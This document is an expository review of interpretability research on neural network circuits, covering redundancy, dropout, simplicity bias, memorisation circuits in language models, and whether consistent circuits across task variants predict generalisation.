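On 30 new images per category, Andrade and Konkle's circuits scored 47.5% on average, compared with 52.3% for the full network. Pruning showed no benefit in this, their only reported test on new images. The result doesn't refute the earlier peak, because here they deliberately pruned until the measure fell below a threshold.

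Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. If so, removing the inhibition could make one category's signal stronger. But these pathways lead to different answers, so the result would be weak evidence about spare pathways to the same answer.

### How dropout rewards spare pathways

Dropout disables random units only during training, and a small calculation shows why this rewards redundancy. Suppose a network has to output 1 and has k separate copies of a circuit, each contributing 1/k. In each copy, the signal passes through s units in a row, and it is lost if any of them is off. Each unit stays on with probability q, and dropout multiplies the activations that remain by 1/q so that the average output is still 1. The random changes in output then add an expected squared error of

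(q^(−s) − 1) / k

With half the units off at each step, this gives:

| Units in each copy | Copies | Added error in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.75 |

Dropout therefore favours both smaller circuits and more copies. The size version predicts that smaller circuits help generalisation, while the redundancy version predicts that more copies hurt it. Lower test error after dropout would be consistent with the size version but would not prove it, because dropout changes circuit size and the number of copies together.

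Averaging exact copies does not reduce test error, so any reduction must come from dropout leading the network to learn a different function, such as one that relies on features that several units can detect.

Moderate dropout is a standard way to reduce overfitting, but Bartoldson and colleagues note that dropout rates above 0.8 make generalisation worse. They regard dropout and pruning as similar kinds of noise, although dropout disables random units briefly and often, while pruning removes chosen units permanently and rarely. Both can lower test error. Their shared noise explains this more easily than the number of pathways does, since pruning removes parts of the network and dropout encourages redundancy.

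It is also unclear how much redundancy dropout creates in real networks. Dropout had a modest effect on the growth of duplicate units in Casper and colleagues' classifiers, and self-repair also occurs in language models trained without it. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work in which disabling a chosen group of features during training made the network more robust to losing that group later. Other units may have learned to replace the group, or the network may have stopped using it.

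### Relying on one simple feature

Dropout inside a network does not guarantee that its pathways use different information. A hundred neurons can all detect the same patch of colour, and they will all fail if the colour changes. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes datasets designed so that a network could use any of many features, each of which predicted the label perfectly.

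One dataset had 50 features, any one of which was enough for perfect accuracy. For the simplest feature, a single boundary separated the two classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four boundaries.

To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its connection to the label. Each of the 50 features was enough to predict the label, but the network used only the simple one. Shuffling that feature reduced performance to chance, and shuffling all 49 others made essentially no difference.

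They found the same with images that combined a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. The networks relied on the digits and ignored the vehicles.

Like the networks that told digits apart by colour, these networks fail when the simple feature stops predicting the label, because they use no other feature. The case for fewer pathways is therefore weaker out of distribution, where a second pathway helps if it relies on a feature that still predicts the label.

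A preference for simplicity can reduce accuracy even on the original distribution. In another version of the dataset, the simple feature was uninformative for 10% of examples, so a network that used only this feature could reach at most 95% accuracy. The networks still relied on it, although any of the other features would have allowed 100%.

Dmitry and Rimsky's network, by contrast, learned both digits and patterns, perhaps because the two were about equally hard to learn. Shah and colleagues made one feature much simpler than the rest. Once a network has used the simple feature to reduce its training error almost to zero, little error remains to make it learn another.

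Later work supports the general pattern. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define the bias precisely and show that networks with one hidden layer have it. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups of examples may be more complex for a network than others.

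Shah and colleagues found that training several networks and combining their predictions can fail to solve the problem. If the networks all rely on the same feature, they make the same errors, which averaging doesn't remove. A method for making the networks diverse has to push them towards different features, for example by penalising a second network for responding to the same parts of the input as the first.

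Choosing between diverse networks, or combining them well, requires knowing which feature has failed. If a change in the data makes the digits meaningless, the network that recognises vehicles will still be right, but if the digits remain reliable and the photographs become blurred, the network that reads the digits is better. The original training data does not reveal this, because both networks fit it equally well.

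### Simplified models on new inputs

A circuit that is sufficient on familiar inputs may also leave out parts that matter on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this by simplifying trained models without retraining them, so extra training could not affect the comparison.

Small transformers were trained to predict which bracket should close next in sequences of 20 kinds of brackets, nested up to ten levels deep. They reached near-perfect accuracy on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% on sequences with deeper nesting than in training.

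The second attention layer finds the unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the vectors this layer compares, keeping only the directions that varied most across a sample of training sequences. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket arrangements. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

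The discarded directions seemed unnecessary in the familiar cases but mattered for generalisation. This is a problem for any measure of circuit size that uses only training inputs. Merrill and colleagues used only training inputs to count active neurons in parity networks, although the small group they found also reproduced the full network's test predictions after the transition. For the bracket models, a circuit that matched the full model on the training distribution could have led to a large underestimate of how well the full model generalises.

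A different simplification had the opposite effect. The attention layer normally spreads its attention over several brackets, but Friedman and colleagues made it attend only to the one with the highest score. The simplified model behaved like the original on new arrangements and did slightly better on deeper nesting. In some of the more deeply nested cases, the original gave the right bracket the highest score but still made a mistake, apparently because it put too much weight on other brackets.

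The two simplifications differ in how well they suit the task. Matching a bracket requires attention to only one place, so removing the rest of the attention brings the model closer to the correct rule. The directions that vary most in the training data have no such connection to the rule. Simplifying a model can therefore improve or worsen generalisation, depending on what it removes.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in larger models trained on Java to predict the next character of code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, predictions changed more often on other programming languages than on Java, especially when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head that seems to do this copying left 75% of such predictions unchanged on Java, but as few as 61% on the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java code made no clear difference,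 perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

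## Memorised examples in language models

When researchers compare circuits across networks, other differences between the networks, such as width or length of training, can affect the result. A single language model can both reproduce particular training examples and apply general rules, so researchers can avoid this problem by comparing circuits within one model. They can extract a circuit for each kind of prediction and check whether the memorised predictions use more components, or different ones.

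### Wrong answers on top of a working rule

*Reason to Rote* trained small transformers on two tasks, with 5% of the training answers deliberately wrong. One task was adding four-digit numbers, with 40,000 sums for training. The other was answering questions that required combining facts about invented people. For example, the model read that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen, and had to answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" By the end of training, the models reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still solved nearly all new problems correctly.

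The addition model learned the rule before it memorised the wrong labels. Early in training it gave the correct sum for almost all the mislabelled examples, although it had seen only wrong sums for them. This order is the reverse of grokking, and not all networks follow it. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, found that two-layer networks learning modular arithmetic fitted wrong labels slightly faster than right ones.

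After the model had memorised a wrong answer, the correct one was often still present inside it. The researchers decoded the activations one layer before the end as if they were the final output. This gave the correct sum for about half of the mislabelled examples and the memorised answer for about 10%. In the last layer, the share with the correct sum fell to almost 0% and the share with the memorised answer rose to almost 100%.

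They then used edge attribution patching to extract one circuit from new problems and another from the mislabelled examples, at faithfulness levels of 90%, 95%, 97% and 99%. The two circuits overlapped substantially on both tasks, and the generalising circuit was often a subset of the memorising one. In the addition model, the memorising circuit included a very large share of all edges.

This supports the size version of the hypothesis, because at equal faithfulness the memorised answers needed the general rule's connections plus others. It is also evidence against the idea that the model switches between two separate circuits. Modular addition, by contrast, looked more like a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one.

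The difference in size may partly come from grouping the examples, because the memorising circuit has to cover hundreds of unrelated exceptions at once. Suppose each exception uses the same 50 edges from the general rule and 10 of its own. Each answer then needs only 60 edges, but a circuit for 100 exceptions needs 50 + 100 × 10, or 1,050. Finding circuits for single examples would show whether memorised predictions need larger circuits or only ones that vary more between examples.

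The overlap also needs a correction for chance, because a memorising circuit that covers most of the edges will contain most of any other circuit. Matching the circuits on faithfulness does not guarantee a fair comparison either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, of two circuits of the same size, faithfulness scores can favour the one that reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

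Interventions give firmer evidence that the memorised answers depend on the rule. To answer a new question about Adam, the model has to work out that his mentor is Drew, but it could recall a memorised answer without this step. Removing the information about the mentor from the activations made the memorised answers substantially less likely, and it harmed answers to new questions even more.

Disabling the attention heads that carry out the two steps similarly caused a large drop in performance on new questions and a smaller drop on memorised answers. The researchers conclude that a memorised answer draws on partial evidence from many places, so losing one source does limited damage. This is not strict redundancy, because none of the sources has to be sufficient alone. The clearest backup in the study was for the general rule. Two heads both read the first relation in the question ("mentor"),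 and the researchers had to disable both to break the reasoning fully.

In the addition model, memorisation made small changes to existing neurons. The training data gave the answer to 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. The most influential neuron for this example normally responds to totals in certain ranges, including 7,000 to 9,000. Memorisation lowered its activation on this example from 2.07 to 0.18 but left its overall pattern of responses largely unchanged. Restoring the neuron activations from before memorisation sharply reduced the memorised answers and hardly affected new addition problems. Because the memorised exceptions and the addition rule share neurons, a count of active neurons could miss the memorisation altogether.

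None of these experiments tests the redundancy version, because in each one the rule and the memorised exception give different answers. A test would need a model that has memorised a correct sum and also computes it.

### Circuits that start and continue a recitation

Text that a model reproduces word for word is a more natural case of memorisation than deliberately wrong labels. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied GPT-Neo-125M, a model about the size of GPT-2 Small. From roughly 16 million Wikipedia passages in its training data, they kept the 4,047 for which the model, given a 50-token prompt, reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They then shortened each prompt until the continuation departed from the original. This located the point where a single token determines whether the model reproduces the passage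 or writes something new.

They built two sets of prompt pairs around that point. The first set is for finding what starts a recitation. Each pair contains a prompt that stops just short of triggering the recitation and a similar prompt, from text the model has not memorised, that leads to the token that would have begun it. The second set is for finding what continues a recitation. Each pair uses the same prompt twice, followed once by the memorised token and once by the token the model ranks highest. In one example, the memorised version describes a man as "a Pakistani field", and the model continues with "hockey". The other version describes him as "a Pakistani politician", and the model continues with "who".

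Lasy and colleagues ranked the edges by EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. The smallest circuit for starting a recitation had 141 edges, or 0.43% of the model's edges, and the one for continuing a recitation had 14. These sizes depended heavily on the procedure. With other scores, and with patching in the opposite direction, the circuits for starting had up to 5,614 edges.

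The small circuits do not suggest that recitation needs unusually many connections. In GPT-2 Small, which has about as many edges in total, the circuit for comparing years had 68 edges and the IOI circuits had about 1,000, although those studies used different methods and thresholds. The 14-edge circuit may have little to do with memory. Its prompts differ by one token, so the circuit only has to carry that token's effect. A model can also predict "hockey" after "Pakistani field" without memorising the article.

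The circuit for starting a recitation also controlled its continuation. When Lasy and colleagues corrupted the circuit's 141 edges, the model's accuracy on the next memorised token fell from 97% to 13%, as low as when they corrupted every edge. The circuits for continuing a recitation did less well at starting one, with faithfulness between 0.41 and 0.73 when the researchers corrupted them.

The researchers then tried both circuits on other kinds of memorised text. The table shows how often the model chose the memorised token. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the 14-edge circuit and the second for the 141-edge one.

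| Text | Intact model | Every edge corrupted | Only the circuit corrupted | Only the circuit intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 78% | 10% | 10% / 9% | 31% / 50% |
| Emails | 86% | 20% | 20% / 3% | 23% / 52% |
| Web pages | 91% | 5% | 4% / 5% | 24% / 47% |

Both circuits transferred well for stopping recitation, but neither was enough to produce it reliably, so they are closer to bottlenecks than to sufficient circuits. The faithfulness scores obscure this because, in the experiments that restored a circuit, they often measured whether the model stopped choosing the alternative token. On web pages, with only the 14 edges intact, the model chose the memorised token 24% of the time and the alternative 8%, so it usually chose neither.

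No spare pathway restored the recitation when these few edges carried the wrong signal, which is evidence against the redundancy version. But the test was harsh, because the corrupted edges actively promoted another continuation. Setting the edges to zero or to their average instead left almost no correct predictions of either token, so those tests provide little evidence about memorisation in particular.

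### Recitation after pruning attention heads

Spare pathways should help a model keep reciting memorised text after pruning. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) tested whether models still recite after losing dispensable attention heads. They trained an on/off gate for each head while keeping the model's weights fixed. The training objective rewarded switching heads off and penalised worse predictions on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

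The table shows how many sequences each model could continue exactly for 32 tokens. Perplexity measures prediction error on WikiText, so lower is better.

| Model | Heads kept | Perplexity | Sequences recited | Same number of heads removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 471 of 1,200 | 10.1 → 9.2 | 5,540 → 473 | perplexity 146.8, 330 recited |
| Pythia-2.8B | 628 of 1,024 | 7.6 → 7.3 | 20,000 → 2,875 | perplexity 18.3, 4,326 recited |
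| Pythia-6.9B | 650 of 1,024 | 6.9 → 6.7 | 20,000 → 3,500 | perplexity 17.2, 4,751 recited |

The experiment shows only that the removed heads were not needed for predicting WikiText, although Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call them redundant. Recitation seems to need heads that ordinary prediction does not, which is consistent with the larger memorising circuits reported in *Reason to Rote*. Pruning harmed recitation much more than ordinary prediction, whereas it should have harmed recitation less if recited text had more spare pathways than ordinary text.

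Exact recitation is a far stricter test than perplexity, however. A model that gets each token right 93% of the time completes 32 tokens in a row only about 10% of the time, so a small loss of accuracy per token could explain most of the drop. The gates were also specific to WikiText, while the memorised sequences came from broader collections of text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report perplexity only on the benchmark that guided the pruning, so the pruned models may have become worse at predicting other text in general.

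One measurement does look like redundancy. On memorised text, heads more often put over 95% of their attention on a single position, and the heads that did so agreed more often on which position. In GPT-2 XL, the top token's score exceeded the runner-up's by an average of 7.7 on memorised text and 2.0 on other text. Pruning halved this lead on memorised text and barely changed it on other text.

Several heads that support the same token could be spare pathways, or each could supply part of the evidence the model needs. The halved lead is consistent with both explanations. Memorised sequences may also be easier to predict. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro describe their explanation as correlational and leave a comparison with equally predictable text to future work.

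### Weight directions that few inputs share

Researchers at Goodfire ranked directions in the space of weights instead of searching for circuits. A direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), the ranking depends on curvature, which describes how sensitive the loss is to such a change. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance t along a direction raises the loss by about

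½ · c · t²

where c is the curvature. If c is large, a small step does a lot of damage. If the direction is flat, the weights can move a long way with little effect.

Earlier work found high curvature around individual memorised examples, because a small change in the weights can destroy an exact recollection. Merullo and colleagues argue that the pattern reverses when one averages over many examples. If each of 1,000 memorised examples relies on its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that example and 0 for the others, each direction has an average curvature of only 0.1. A direction that all the examples share, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1 and therefore ranks higher.

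Exact curvature takes too much computation for a large model, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, K-FAC finds the main patterns j in the incoming activations, with strengths μⱼ, and the main patterns i in the gradients at the output, with strengths λᵢ. Each pair of patterns defines a direction with estimated curvature λᵢμⱼ. The researchers kept the highest-curvature pairs that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the part of the matrix along the remaining pairs. In OLMo-2 7B, they edited two matrices in each of three MLP layers.

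The edit reduced the share of memorised training passages that the model reproduced exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. For memorised historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The researchers needed examples of memorised text only to choose which layers to edit. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit also reduced the model's general ability somewhat.

They applied the same method to an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels. The classifier had given the wrong training label for 81.6% of the mislabelled images. Afterwards it gave that label for 3.5% of them and the true label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. As in *Reason to Rote*, a general answer seems to have been available even where the network had memorised a wrong one.

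The language model's other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

Memorisation and generalisation are hard to separate cleanly in arithmetic, because a rule for addition works on sums the model has never seen. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same reasoning steps as the original but could no longer do the final sum, calculating 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

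Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or that precise calculation may need directions with few other uses. Average curvature cannot distinguish between these explanations. If only one input in 1,000 needs a rule, and the rule has a curvature of 1 on those inputs and 0 on the rest, its average curvature is 0.001. The rule would rank below the memorised examples in the calculation above, however well it generalised.

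Factual recall depends on frequency in the same way. The model's accuracy changed little on the most common kinds of relation, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on one of the rarest, a company's chief executive. The ranking therefore seems to reflect how many inputs share a direction, which is closest to the consistency version of the hypothesis. It does not measure circuit size or the number of spare pathways.

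Curvature may not be essential to the result. A simpler edit, which removed the weakest directions of the weight matrices without using any data, reduced recitation to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations, at about the same perplexity. The curvature method had a clearer advantage in the image classifier and on quotations in a smaller language model.

Some of the memorised text also survived the edit. When the researchers perturbed the position of the prompt, the average length of exact recitation grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found in a controlled setting that memorised natural text becomes entangled with general language ability, which makes it difficult to remove after training. They instead activate a separate set of neurons for each repeated sequence during training, so that the memorised content is easier to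 remove later. Developers may therefore have to build in separate circuits for memorised text.

### Recognising memorisation in a single prediction

In all these experiments, researchers started from examples they already believed the model had memorised. None of the measures can yet reliably identify memorisation in a prediction of unknown origin, and even an exact match with the training data is not proof. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares OLMo-3-32B with a reference model on Python functions. OLMo completed 1.6% of them almost word for word, and the reference model completed 1.2%. Only 0.5% were functions that OLMo reproduced and the reference model did not. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who had shown that models can complete some texts exactly without having seen them verbatim in training.

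The internal signals can also miss memorised answers or flag ones that weren't memorised. In the addition model, a conflict between the last two layers could reveal a memorised wrong answer but not a memorised correct one, which would cause no conflict. A large lead for the top token may only mean that the token is easy to predict. Memorised text activates the flattest directions more than other text does, by 23% on average in one layer of OLMo-2 7B, but arithmetic also relies on these directions. A detector based on them could therefore flag a correct calculation as memorised.

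Curvature has a similar limit in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how sharply the loss curves as the input changes. A gap between the curvature on training and validation images marked a model's transition to memorising, but the curvature at an individual image did not reflect that image's copy count.

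In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) come closer to a test for single sequences. They took checkpoints from the training of Pythia models, simulated a training step on a sequence, and measured how closely the change in weights matched the direction that would reduce the loss on that sequence. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequently repeated memorised sequences, about 0.25 for rare memorised sequences, and 0.18 for non-memorised sequences. A classifier that used this and related measurements predicted memorisation better than one that used only the loss, especially in larger models and early in training.

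This test requires the exact sequence and access to the weights, and early predictions also require saved checkpoints. The memorisation labels were unstable too. When Eichin and colleagues checked an existing list of memorised sequences, 10% to 20% did not reproduce exactly, probably because of small numerical differences.

They also used only 128 sequences, half of them memorised. A detector that works on such a balanced set can do badly on ordinary output. Suppose it catches 90% of memorised outputs and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On a balanced set, nine in ten of its flags are correct. If only 1% of 10,000 outputs are memorised, it flags 90 outputs correctly and 990 wrongly, so only one flag in twelve is correct.

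## Whether a model uses the same circuit across versions of a task

Researchers cannot yet tell from a model's internals whether a single answer is memorised, but they can compare the circuits it uses on many versions of a task. The consistency version of the hypothesis predicts that a model will generalise better if it uses the same circuit for all of them. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, supports this prediction by arguing that a model that learns a separate procedure for each input length must fail beyond some length, because it can hold only a limited number of procedures.

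The argument rules out infinitely many special cases, but it doesn't show that the model uses a single procedure. A model could cover every length with two procedures, one for even lengths and one for odd lengths.

### Circuits as rankings of edges

Most methods for finding circuits force a decision about which edges to keep. Sun avoids this by giving every edge a score and calls the result a soft circuit. The score of edge e is

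c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(full model)]

where L measures how bad the model's output is and the average runs over the inputs of a task. For addition, Sun uses the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the edge, and estimates it with EAP-IG.

Sun then divides the task into subtasks, such as sums with different numbers of digits, and finds a soft circuit for each. The similarity K of two soft circuits is Spearman's rank correlation between their edge scores. It is 1 if both put the edges in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Circuit stability is

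stability = average of K(c_s, c_s′) over pairs of subtasks s and s′

Common subtasks get more weight in this average. If the task can be divided in several ways, the division with the lowest average determines the result. Sun also calls two circuits α-equivalent if their similarity is at least α.

A rank correlation gives every edge the same weight, which can be misleading because most edges do very little. Gemma-2-2B, the model in Sun's addition study, has about 79,000 edges. If two soft circuits agree perfectly on the 200 most important edges and order the rest at random, their rank correlation is about 0.01. If they have entirely different top 200 edges but agree on the order of the rest, it is about 0.99. Sun partly addresses this by also comparing the top 200 components directly for a few subtasks, and finds large overlaps between circuits with a high rank correlation.

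### Sixty-four kinds of addition

In the addition study, each of the two numbers had between one and eight digits, which gives 64 subtasks. At a similarity threshold of 0.6, their circuits fell into roughly five families:

- both numbers have the same number of digits
- their lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

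At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks belonged to one family, and as the threshold approached 1, every subtask became its own family. Most of the splitting happened between 0.58 and 0.79. The count of five families therefore depends on the threshold as much as on the model, as with any count based on clustering.

Two circuits in the same family can also be dissimilar, because a chain of similar pairs can link them. If circuit A has a correlation of 0.6 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.6 with C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as −0.28.

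The families correspond to differences in accuracy. Addition gives the same result in either order, so Sun argues that a model that understands addition should treat 12,345 + 67 and 67 + 12,345 alike. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuits for sums with a longer first number and a longer second number separated at a threshold of only 0.53. The model was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, and swapping the numbers could change its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy also fell steeply between some neighbouring subtasks from different families, such as six plus six digits and six plus seven.

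Within a family, accuracy declined more smoothly. Sun fitted curves to two of the families, and the curves explained over 99% of the variation in each. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each curve had three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only about eight points.

Sun does not calculate the correlation between circuit similarity and accuracy across the 64 subtasks, and the direction of causation is unclear. A change of circuit might make the model fail, or the model might guess when a sum is too hard, and guessing might involve different components.

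A language model may also have no single procedure for addition that it could reuse across versions of the task. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". For example, one neuron could make all answers between 60 and 69 more likely, while another does the same for all answers that end in 6. Together they would pick out 66 for 44 + 22, and a different sum would need a different combination of neurons. The neuron in *Reason to Rote* that responded to totals in certain ranges could implement a heuristic of this kind.

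Sun cites Nikankin and colleagues among several groups who traced numerical abilities to a common set of attention heads and MLP layers. The single family at a threshold of 0.4 fits that finding. A model could use the same layers for every sum but different neurons within them, so its circuit would look consistent when compared by layer but not by neuron. Such a model would still generalise to new two-digit sums if its heuristics together covered all of them, however many heuristics it used, but it might fail on longer sums.

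### When circuits ought to differ

Sun's second study used phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and logical expressions made of True, False and operators such as "not". If "not" is the only operator, parentheses don't change an expression's value, so "not (not True)" is equivalent to "not not True". But the model used significantly different circuits for expressions with and without parentheses, and adding parentheses reduced its accuracy by 40%.

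Parentheses can change the value of an expression that contains both "not" and "and". By the usual rules, "not False and False" is false, while "not (False and False)" is true. Sun therefore expected a good model to use different circuits for the two forms. The model did so, and parentheses hardly affected its accuracy. The same happened when Sun added "or".

The circuits differed in all three cases, but accuracy fell in only one, so a difference between circuits did not by itself predict failure. Sun concludes that more stability is not always better and that its value depends on what is already known about the task. This makes the consistency version harder to refute, unless researchers say whether a difference is harmful or appropriate before they see the accuracy. Otherwise, they could choose whichever label fits the result.

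The rules of logic don't fully determine how many circuits to expect. A model could have one general procedure that evaluates the innermost parentheses first and then works outwards. This procedure would apply to every expression, with or without parentheses, so a good model would not need two circuits even for "and".

In the third study, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sport were plausible, such as a footballer scoring a touchdown. The task has no obvious subtasks, so Sun divided the questions into five random groups. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, raised accuracy and circuit stability in both models.

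Random groups contain the same kinds of question, so their circuits should differ only through sampling error. Sun acknowledges that the experiment in a sense measures the variance of the circuit estimates. Chain-of-thought could reduce that variance without changing how the model works, because longer answers provide more tokens to average over. Suppose the true edge scores have variance 1 and each estimate adds independent noise with variance v. Two estimates of the same circuit then have a correlation of about 1/(1 + v), so reducing v from 1 to 0.1 raises the correlation from about 0.5 to 0.91.

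### Numerals and number words

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) chose versions of a task that should clearly have the same answer. They wrote 2,000 problems that add or subtract two or three numbers, each with two or three digits. Every problem appears in numerals ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

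Researchers usually find a circuit by looking for the units that favour the correct answer. The models got most of the verbal problems wrong, so these may not be the units they relied on. De Varda and colleagues therefore used each model's own answers. They gave the model 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, recorded its two answers, right or wrong, and looked for the MLP units that made it favour the first answer over the second. The top 1% of units formed the circuit for that format.

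All the circuits in a model are therefore the same size, so the study measures consistency rather than circuit size. The table shows how much each verbal circuit overlapped with the numeric one and how well that overlap predicted accuracy across the 13 models.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap (Jaccard index) | Correlation of overlap and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
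| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An index of 0.145 means that the English and numeric circuits shared about a quarter of their units. Two random circuits of this size would have an index of about 0.005. Even a model with perfect accuracy might not reach an index of 1, because the English version requires it to read number words as well as add.

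In every model, the overlap with the numeric circuit was greatest for English and smallest for Italian, and accuracy followed the same order. With only three languages, many other explanations would fit. For instance, the models probably saw far more English than Italian in training, which could affect both overlap and accuracy.

The correlations across the 13 models are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.34 to 0.92 for English and about −0.11 to 0.81 for Italian, so the correlation may not really differ between the two languages. Model size could contribute to all three correlations if larger models calculate better and share more units between formats.

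Comparing problems within one model and one language removes these influences. For each problem, de Varda and colleagues summed the attribution scores of the units in the numeric circuit and called the total the loading. Correctly solved problems had a significantly higher loading in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlation between loading and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian.

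Models almost always answered problems with a low loading incorrectly. A high loading made a correct answer more likely but far from certain. De Varda and colleagues conclude that the measure predicts failure more reliably than success. In Italian, however, the median model failed 93% of the problems, so always predicting failure would be right that often without looking at any circuit.

Similarity to the numeric circuit predicted accuracy in other formats only when the researchers extracted that circuit from numeric problems the models could solve. A model can consistently apply a faulty circuit, as with the small bracket-matching circuit that failed on all sufficiently long lists.

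For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers compared loading with simpler predictors. One was the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In a combined statistical model, these were the shares of variation in correctness attributed to each:

| Language | Circuit loading | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
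| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Entropy did as well as loading or better, and it requires only the model's output. Loading still added some information in all three languages. Loading also matched or beat two probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict correctness from the model's activations. But the probes had been trained only on numeric problems, so they also had to generalise to number words.

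### Photographs, paintings and sketches

For image classifiers, the versions of a task can be different styles of picture. PACS, a common test set, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes of object. Researchers train a network on three of these styles, called domains, and test it on the fourth to measure out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the test result from circuits in the training domains alone.

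They extract a circuit for each class in each domain, such as one for dogs in photographs and another for dogs in sketches. To compare two circuits, they treat them as graphs and count the small tree-shaped patterns that both contain, which gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Let S_ij be the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in another. With c classes, the Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) is

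CAS = (1/c) · Σ S_ii − (1/(c(c − 1))) · Σ S_ij, where the second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j

The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Suppose the only two classes are dog and horse, and the similarities are 0.8 for dog and dog, 0.7 for horse and horse, and 0.3 and 0.2 for the two mixed pairs. The score is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

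CAS is higher when a network's circuits stay the same across domains and differ between classes. A network that used one circuit for every class would have a similarity of 1 everywhere, but the second term would bring its CAS to 0.

#### What the score needs and how well it works

Banerjee and colleagues' method needs labelled images from several training domains, although they describe it as a prediction from a network's weights alone. It needs no images from the new domain. They insert small trainable modules (adapters) into a pretrained network and train them on images from the training domains. They then switch off units one by one, using images of a given class, and keep the units that most affect the score for that class. With only one training domain, the correlation between CAS and accuracy was 0.39 to 0.52.

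The main experiment covered 48 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four training objectives and three regularisation settings. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with accuracy in the new domain. Office-Home (65 classes) and DomainNet (345 classes) are harder image collections.

| Measure | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
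| Validation accuracy in training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA, the best activation measure | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

CKA compares patterns of activation, not the connections between units. Validation accuracy is the more important baseline, because anyone with labelled source images can measure it without extracting circuits. CAS still did better on all three collections.

Networks trained with an objective that encourages the same predictor to work in every domain had higher CAS scores and higher accuracy than networks trained in the standard way. The objective could have changed the circuits and the accuracy separately, as weight decay might do in parity networks. But CAS also ranked networks well by accuracy when they shared an objective, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96, so differences between objectives cannot fully explain the link between CAS and accuracy.

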